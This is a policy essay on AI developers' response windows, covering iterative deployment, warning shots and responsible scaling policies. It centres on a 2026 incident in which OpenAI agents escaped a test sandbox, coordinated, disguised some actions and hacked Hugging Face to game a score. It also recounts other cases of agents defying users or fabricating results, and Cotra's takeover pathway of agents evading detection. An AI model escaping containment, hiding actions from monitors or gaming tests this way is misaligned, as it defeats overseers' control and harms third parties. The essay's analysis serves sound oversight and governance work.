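The staged release of GPT-2 took nine months. Suppose a developer also needs nine months after releasing a model to have its lessons ready for the next training run, and finishes a new model every three months. The lessons from a model released in January would then be ready in October, too late for the models finished in April and July.

Suppose also that failures first become visible when models have a tenth of the time horizon at which they could do irreversible harm. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models reach the harmful level 12 months later. The developer finishes four more models in that time but completes only one turn of the loop. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, models take 23 months to reach that level, enough for two turns. A developer can respond faster with monitors and limits on access, because these can be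 added to an existing model.

Internal use makes the problem worse because a fault could reach the next model before any customer has used the current one. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the humans.

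A model can also become dangerous before its release. On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI says a model at this level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Public release could not have provided the first warning, because OpenAI already had this evidence.

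OpenAI had already slowed down by then, after its agents exploited systems at the AI company Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools, so it could have missed failures in the others. Its new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it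 covers.

Restricting one model does not necessarily slow a company down. In the week after OpenAI tightened security for Astra, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the fall. Those other models could still improve while staff learned how to make Astra safe.

In a two-year window, a developer could complete a nine-month loop twice, and users and regulators would see several generations of models. In a six-month window, it could not complete the loop even once. It would not have time to train the next model on what it had learned, but it could still restrict access, add monitors or return to an older model. In a window of under six weeks, the developer would learn almost nothing from public release in time to use it, and a two-week pause like OpenAI's would take up at least a third of the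 window. The developer would depend on monitoring its own internal use, and on having decided beforehand who can stop a model and on what evidence.

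## Warning shots: expecting a smaller disaster to prompt action

Iterative deployment relies on developers learning from their own failures. Some people hope that one failure will be bad enough to make governments and rival companies act too. A *warning shot* is an AI failure serious enough to prompt action but limited enough to leave time for it. People who count on one expect legislators to do little about a danger they know only from forecasts, but much more once it has hurt somebody.

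Some campaigners openly hope for a warning shot, which others in AI safety find callous. But a person can expect a smaller disaster and prepare for it without wishing for one.

### Why a smaller disaster might come first

Early arguments about AI risk often assumed that a misaligned AI would behave well until it was strong enough to take over, so people would see no failure while they could still respond. This is less certain now that companies replace their models every few months. A model that expected retraining to change its aims might make an early, clumsy attempt, because it could lose its chance by waiting. A model that could pass its aims on to its successor would have less reason to hurry.

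Models' abilities are also uneven. A model that is excellent at breaking into computers may be poor at judging whether anyone will notice, so it may overestimate its chances of success and fail in public. If progress is gradual, or stalls for a while, more models will pass through the stage where they can do damage but can't escape control. Misuse is another likely source of early accidents, because criminals will not wait for the most capable model.

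Small failures are already common. METR has counted 44 cases of agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or making up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that one of its models had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Anthropic found out when a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from the model, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

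A larger failure could change what is politically possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that much stronger action may eventually be justified, but that this would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write rules for it. A warning shot could provide that evidence and detail.

A smaller disaster would also give engineers a real failure to study. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that US investigators examine every aeroplane crash closely, and that fatal accidents now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes, and six of the seven later Apollo missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt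 that AI companies can learn in this way. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. To help find such causes, METR wants outside experts to have the right to run the models involved in the worst incidents and analyse their training data.

Preparing for a warning shot is easier to defend than simply waiting for one. After a shock, politicians tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the September 11 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. People who want a sensible response to an AI disaster therefore need to draft it beforehand and explain to officials what such a disaster would mean. They can also agree on which events should trigger which measures, which is easier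 to do fairly before anyone knows which company will be at fault.

### What a warning shot has to achieve

Five conditions have to hold for a warning shot to work, and each depends on the ones before it.

A warning shot has to occur while there is still time to prevent something worse. A severe pandemic started with AI's help would be a very poor one, for example, because governments would be too busy coping with it to supervise AI companies, which might carry on much as before.

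People who can act then have to notice it. Technical seriousness matters less than disruption to everyday life. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Harm that builds up slowly may never draw this kind of attention, because people get used to each stage.

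They also have to attribute the failure to AI, which would be hard after a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and an engineered virus may carry no trace of the AI that helped design it. The AI's developer might have a record of the conversations, but this would help only if the developer could connect them to the outbreak and was willing to tell the authorities.

After that, people have to believe that the failure came from a continuing danger and wasn't a fluke. Finally, the response has to address that danger and take effect in time. For example, an AI-assisted cyberattack could easily lead to more spending on AI for cyber defence, which might be a good idea but would do nothing about misaligned models inside AI companies.

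If each condition had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had, there would be a 33% chance that all five hold. At 90% each, the chance would be 59%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but even someone fairly optimistic about every step should not be confident that all five will hold.

### How a warning can be wasted

One objection is that the idea is circular, because a failure usually counts as a warning shot only if it is serious enough to prompt action. A person who says "I will take this risk seriously after a warning shot" may then be saying only that they will be convinced when something convinces them. And because a warning shot does limited harm, people can always read it as good news. After a near miss, one person concludes that disaster was close and another that the safeguards worked. An AI's early attempts to deceive people may look so incompetent that people laugh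 at them, and after the developer has patched a few, the next one attracts little attention.

The objection is right about how people often use the term, but they can avoid the problem by naming in advance which observable events will count. For instance, a government could decide now to open an investigation whenever an AI agent enters another organisation's computers without being told to by a person. Whether that has happened is a question of fact, though people could still argue about what it means.

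A second objection comes from history, and COVID-19 is the usual example. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more infectious. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether a leak caused the pandemic, but they argue that after millions of deaths, even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. A ban would have affected few researchers. But when they wrote in August 2025, the research was continuing largely unhindered around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. They think the subject may even be harder to deal with now because it has become partisan. Governments have also done surprisingly little about less controversial precautions, such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for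 new viruses.

The comparison is worrying but not exact. Governments responded strongly to COVID-19 itself, with lockdowns and new vaccines, but did much less to prevent the next pandemic. A warning shot from AI has to lead to prevention. But the case for banning the research failed because nobody could establish whether a laboratory was to blame. An AI company usually has records of what its models did, which should make the cause easier to establish if the company checks them and is honest about what it finds.

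The third objection is that capable systems may hide their failures. Most of the failures people see will come from models too weak to hide them. As models improve, visible failures could become rarer because the models are safer or because they are better at concealment, and an outsider might not be able to tell which. Yudkowsky and Soares add that danger need not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so systems may show no clearly alarming behaviour while they are still weak enough to be harmless.

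### The attack on Hugging Face, by date

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to do better on the test.

The first signs came much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first improper message between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. A team inside the company observed both kinds of behaviour in late May. The attack began on 8 July, so OpenAI's adaptation window for preventing it was 43 days, counting from 26 May.

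OpenAI missed two further chances. On 27 June, 11 days before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents moving through the company's network. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the company opened a security incident and closed some of the gaps. But the leaders of that response did not know about the communication between agents or understand its importance. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had begun the attack.

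Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion. A day later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI began investigating after an internal alert on 19 July and discovered on 20 July that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

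OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the public still depends on OpenAI's account of the missed signs in May and June.

The main government response came on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. On the same day, The New York Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees had written to executives months before the attack, warning that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra precautions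 followed. If "months" means at least two, the employees wrote by early May, before the first improper message. Their emails described a gap in monitoring rather than a particular failure, and OpenAI later confirmed that its monitors for models' written reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the attack.

The table compares each delay with a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

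| Stage | Days | Share of one doubling | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signs (26 May) to start of attack (8 July) | 43 | 39% | 1.31 times |
| Start of attack to Hugging Face's notice (16 July) | 8 | 7% | 1.05 times |
| Hugging Face's notice to OpenAI's disclosure (21 July) | 5 | 5% | 1.03 times |
| OpenAI's disclosure to the reports (26 August) | 36 | 33% | 1.26 times |
| The reports to the accord (29 September) | 34 | 31% | 1.24 times |
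| Whole period | 126 | 115% | 2.2 times |

The whole period lasted a little over four months. On this trend, if the best models could complete ten-hour tasks in late May, they could complete tasks of about 22 hours when the accord was signed. With the older doubling time of seven months, they would have reached about 15 hours.

It took 56 of the 126 days for the public to learn whose models were responsible. Most of that time went into understanding the problem, since a team at OpenAI had already detected part of it in May. Others at the company needed to know what that team had seen, and they needed a rule requiring them to stop.

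### The last clear warning, or a security failure

Ajeya Cotra, who had argued with Narayanan about how much warning society would get, was one of the investigators from METR and Redwood Research. Writing in a personal capacity in late August, she called the attack a major warning shot and argued it might be the last one.

Cotra compared the July incident with the cheating that researchers had publicly documented six months earlier, when single agents typically altered a test or read an answer they should not have seen. This time, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack. Cotra wrote that, compared with the earlier cases, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company.

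In the path Cotra describes, agents would first secretly establish a lasting operation inside the company. They would weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models as these were built. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gradually gain control of how it developed future models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models too. Cotra's near-term forecast covers only the first step. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to establish such an operation within six months of late August, so by the end of February 2027.

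She fears there will be no clearer warning because later agents could hide better. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scoring system and made little effort to fool people. Even so, agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied. The examples they found were small and fairly obvious, but more thorough disguises would have been harder to find. AI companies could also play down the next incident.

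Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression, and there is no agreed scale to check it against. The later steps also require agents to keep a secret for months and work together reliably, whereas the agents in July often got in one another's way, and some refused to take part. The argument that future agents could hide better is stronger, and it does not depend on that figure. The investigators found agents working on concealment without being told to.

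Several security specialists see the same events as an ordinary human failure. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that isolated software environments are notoriously insecure. This one was never fully sealed, because the models could still connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf has audited safety systems for nuclear plants, which often keep critical computers physically disconnected from the internet. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software company Semgrep, points out that the AI did not design the experiment, lower its own safeguards or decide to continue after the warning signs. "Humans did that," he says in Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. The AI critic Gary Marcus blames OpenAI's management and wants it replaced. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*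 (Marcus, 2026), he writes that the supposedly rogue agents do what their makers program them to do.

OpenAI's own findings strongly support this reading. The company had run the tests without many of the protections it uses for customers. When it later repeated them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software around the model, the tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

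But poor security explains how the agents got out better than why they tried. OpenAI found that similar conduct had become more common during training, where models sometimes earned rewards for it. Better isolation would not remove that tendency, and it would be hard to apply everywhere because customers want agents that can use the internet. Even a hundredfold reduction in breakouts, say from one in 50 tasks to one in 5,000, would leave a company running a million tasks with 200 cases. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the ways out but cannot patch everything a creative AI might do.

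The two readings of what happened in July can both be true, but Khlaaf and Thomas disagree with Cotra about whether good engineering can keep up with later models. If Khlaaf and Thomas are right, companies already know most of what they need to do and should face consequences for not doing it. Cotra's view implies that companies should take the same measures but expect them to stop working at some point.

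### Which conditions the attack met

The attack was suitable as a warning shot because it was serious and affected a real company, but did not damage anything that people's lives depended on. Booth notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

People noticed the attack partly by luck. The victim, Hugging Face, is a technology company that detected the intrusion and said so publicly. OpenAI then chose to disclose its part. Laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report safety failures only if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most failures small enough to be useful as warnings would fall below that threshold. After the attack, Anthropic confirmed three similar cases involving its own models, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation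 framework* (2026), and Meta disclosed one. It is hard to say when the public would have heard of these cases if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

Attribution went well. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face suspected from the start that an AI agent was acting on its own, but took several more days to learn whose it was. That delay is probably close to the best case, because both companies had detailed records and an attacker who wanted to stay anonymous would not have come forward after five days.

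People were more divided about what to believe. Few denied that the attack had happened, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". But OpenAI's openness made some observers suspicious, because a company that sells AI may benefit from stories about how powerful its models are. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the July disclosure was "very obviously a PR announcement first". Others accepted the facts and drew the same conclusion as Khlaaf or Thomas. So the attack left people convinced that AI companies had a problem containing their models, but less convinced that the models were misaligned in a way that would get worse.

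OpenAI responded by withdrawing the model mainly responsible, holding back some training and extending its monitoring. These steps addressed the causes it had found. Government action was slower and weaker. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of the August reports. In September the federal framework for evaluating new models still had no standard for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so the next warning might be no easier to notice.

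*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) treats the accord that followed as Washington's response to all of that year's AI safety failures. However, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a meeting about Americans' fears of the technology more generally, at a time when many communities were opposing new data centres. The attack was only part of the reason for the accord. The Associated Press also notes that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had previously promised them. Amodei, by then one of the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown, signed the accord but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

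The attack therefore met the first three conditions and part of the fourth. It met the fifth only inside OpenAI, and nobody can yet be sure that the new safeguards will hold for more capable models. If the kind of dangerous operation Cotra fears never happens, a modest response will have been enough, but that would be luck and wouldn't show that the warning had worked.

### How much time the strategy needs

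The Hugging Face case gives a rough idea of how long it takes for a warning shot to prompt action. A voluntary agreement came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure and 126 days after the first signs. Binding rules would have taken longer. Many features of the case also favoured a quick response, including a victim that spoke up and a developer that confessed.

With a window of two years or more, the strategy is reasonable. The same 126 days would take up about 17% of two years, leaving time to investigate the failure and pass a law. There might be several warnings, so people who dismissed one could learn from the next. The main danger would be that people got used to the warnings. A government could guard against this by deciding in advance what it would do after a second or third incident.

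In a six-month window, the timetable from late May would take 126 of about 182 days, leaving eight weeks to carry out whatever people had agreed. New legislation would be the first response to become impractical. An investigation like METR and Redwood's would still be possible, but officials would have to act on it with powers they already had. Cotra's forecast roughly matches this case. The accord took up the first of the six months she expected, and the companies still had to put it into practice.

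If the window is under six weeks, it matters a great deal when it starts. Six weeks from 26 May ended on 7 July, the day before the attack began, when nobody outside OpenAI knew anything was wrong. Even if the six weeks had started with OpenAI's public disclosure, they would have ended on 1 September, six days after the reports came out. There would be too little time to reach a shared understanding or pass legislation, and people would have to act before they knew what had happened.

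Preparation would help most in this last case, and it would have to happen inside the companies. On 27 June the staff on call had an alert and the ability to stop the test, but they had to judge whether the alert was serious enough to do so. Under a standing rule that any unauthorised movement through the network ends the test, they would have stopped it two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop and restart a test. If stopping the test had prevented the attack, the public would never have heard of the incident, and rival companies would have had one less reason to check their own models.

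## Responsible scaling: promising safeguards at set danger levels

When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, OpenAI's staff had to decide on the spot whether the test was dangerous enough to stop. With a *responsible scaling commitment*, a developer settles such questions in advance by promising to have specific safeguards in place before it trains or releases models above a set level of danger. A test result is enough to trigger the response, so the developer doesn't have to wait for an accident.

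### If a model can do this, the safeguard must be ready

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He thought that even the most powerful models of the time were not capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, such as by helping people develop biological weapons. But capabilities could change quickly and unpredictably, and companies and governments wanted to prepare without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Under an if-then commitment, a developer needs a given safeguard only if its model has the dangerous ability that the safeguard addresses.

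Suppose the danger is that a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer sets this ability as a threshold, designs a test for it, and chooses safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer pauses training or release until they are.

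People who think the danger is far away can easily accept such a promise, since they don't expect to have to keep it soon. But the approach needs enough time at three points. The test has to detect the ability before it becomes dangerous, and engineers have to finish the safeguards before the ability arrives. If the developer has to pause, rivals must not overtake it during the pause with models that have weaker safeguards.

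### What three companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, and AI that automates research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls an ability "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets similar thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels.

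| Framework | When the company tests | Safety margin between tests | If a model crosses a threshold early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No fixed interval for tests, but a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks | No set figure | Anthropic follows its own safety plans and reports the risk; it promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
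| OpenAI (April 2025) | Before each release or major internal use that could plausibly reach a new threshold | No set figure, but OpenAI treats a test result as the least a model can do | At High, no release without safeguards; at Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Regularly, and when a model may be an exceptional advance | An alert level low enough to give warning if a model might reach the threshold before the next test | A response plan, and no general release until the company has approved the case for safety |

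The first versions of all three companies' policies were more specific. They tied testing to *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. OpenAI planned to test after each doubling, Anthropic after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after each sixfold increase. Of the current versions, only Google DeepMind's links the alert level to the time until the next test, without giving a number.

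All three also leave the final judgement to the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI generally doesn't say how sure it has to be that a safeguard works. A promise to use "sufficient" safeguards commits a developer to little if the developer alone decides what is sufficient.

OpenAI's preliminary evidence about Astra, from 7 August, tested the Critical rule. The company paused some internal work on the model, according to iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026), so the framework did affect its actions. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite only on 18 August, 11 days after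 the first evidence. OpenAI took until 1 September, 25 days after that evidence, to conclude in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, and it had not specified the safeguards for that level in advance.

### When capability doubles between two tests

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100, and the developer sets the alarm at 50. The developer tests the model every 3.6 months, which is also how long its capability takes to double. In January the model scores 49, which does not set off the alarm. At the next test, in the second half of April, it scores 98. This sets off the alarm, but the model will reach 100 about three days later. If engineers need another 3.6 months to build the safeguard, the developer has to pause for almost all of that time.

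To avoid the pause, the developer needs an alarm that goes off earlier. The margin it needs is the dangerous score divided by the alarm score:

required margin = 2^((time between tests + time to build the safeguard) ÷ doubling time)

Here both times are 3.6 months, so the margin has to be 2², or 4, and the alarm should be set at 25. A model that scores just under 25 in January then scores just under 50 in April, which leaves the engineers 3.6 months. Doubling the speed of progress squares the required margin, so if capability doubles every 1.8 months, the margin has to be 2⁴, or 16, and the alarm should be set at about 6. A developer that kept the alarm at 25 would again get almost no warning.

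A very early alarm has drawbacks too. The developer would have to build expensive safeguards for models that are nowhere near dangerous, and staff might start to ignore the alarm. Tests of weak models are also poor evidence about abilities that are still far off.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and set a sixfold margin. Under those two rules alone, a model could fall just short of triggering the alarm at one test and have four times the effective compute by the next, when a further 1.5-fold increase would take it to the threshold. Anthropic's current policy gives ninefold growth a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a 1.5-fold increase takes about 67 days, and at twice the rate, about 34. Anthropic also had to test every three months, which would usually have given it more warning.

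This arithmetic assumes that capability grows smoothly, and it may not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its case on misalignment that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Existing tests also become less informative as models improve. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. METR has also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

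### The promise in practice, from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic described the first levels in detail but left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

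A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own rules. It found that its latest tests had finished three days late and that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin. It explained that the shorter interval led to rushed tests, and that the science of testing could not support a precise margin.

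Both explanations are plausible, since a bad test every three months may be worse than a good one every six. But the change also gave models more time to cross a threshold undetected. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 3.2 between tests instead of 1.8. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it reached the current one.

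The best evidence for if-then commitments came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. These mainly protect against people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution, though it was not certain that its models had passed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, automated filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. It also found the costs reasonable.

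The safeguards were slow to arrive, coming into force 20 months after the first policy and seven months after Anthropic published a detailed plan for them. In the month they took effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, whom the company considered less relevant to the dangers at that level. Activating a safeguard also doesn't guarantee that it keeps working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts that the company later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed.

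### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are in the recommendations, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It sets goals for its own work in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, but these goals are not binding, and Anthropic will grade its own progress on them.

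Anthropic's main reason is competition. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, it may lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the least careful companies will set the pace of development. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to be clearer. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. It had hoped to use clear results to persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain ones were much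 less persuasive. Meanwhile, competitiveness and growth had become higher priorities than safety in Washington.

Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND says its security standard for defending against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" to meet and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose.

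For these reasons, a strict promise would be hard to keep, but a lone pause may still be useful. Suppose a company leads its rivals by two months and needs seven months to build a safeguard. If it pauses and they don't, its rivals will lead for the last five months. The harm to safety depends on how much worse the rivals' safeguards are and whether any of them pause too. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, so a company's example can influence others, though publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work.

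### What the critics object to

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the charge that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February revision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

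The dates support the critics. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it removed the promise to pause. Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, but a promise is of little use if a developer withdraws it when it may soon apply.

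Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably dangerous model. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all such competitors have good safety measures and that Anthropic's are worse. But it doesn't promise to delay if a close rival has poor safeguards, which it considers likely. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case.

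Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in the risk reports that responsible scaling now relies on heavily. METR examined Anthropic's first report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Mowshowitz, writing about the second in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review but had not. He also finds it odd that Anthropic's core threats leave out cyberattacks, the danger for which OpenAI's first Critical model crossed the threshold.

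*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* criticises the whole approach. It suggests that people in 2020 would have promised to pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done this or come close, yet companies have not paused. The argument is a useful check on developers who keep raising their thresholds. But a threshold set early can also be wrong. In 2023 Anthropic decided that models with an early ability to copy themselves and survive on their own would need stricter safeguards. A year later it concluded that this level of ability did not justify them. A developer needs some freedom to correct such mistakes, though an outside body could approve the changes.

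### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic reached one of its most important thresholds in November 2026. Under the current policy, the threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of AI, on a trend that seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

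In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in the review, concluded from METR's public findings that the threshold had been crossed.

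On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Eight days later it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. That statement came 118 days after 15 July, slightly longer than the time horizon takes to double at the newer pace.

Using forecasts is sensible, because faster research shows up in benchmarks only after it has produced a better model. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

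Under the original design, a company at such a threshold would have had to pause unless it had the safeguards. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep logs of all its critical development work, and use AI systems to search those logs for sabotage. If it redacts the public Risk Report on such models so heavily that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions, it must also show at least one external reviewer a version with few or no redactions.

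Even so, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic's release pause is evidence that a company may act cautiously without a binding promise, but the company decided when to start it and can decide when to end it. A pause in general release also does not by itself stop internal use.

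### What a shorter window leaves of the promise

In a two-year window, a developer on Anthropic's schedule would publish four to eight Risk Reports. If it needed 20 months to prepare safeguards, as Anthropic did for ASL-3, it would finish four months before the window closed. The promise would be the weakest point, because a company would have plenty of time in two years to rewrite it. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

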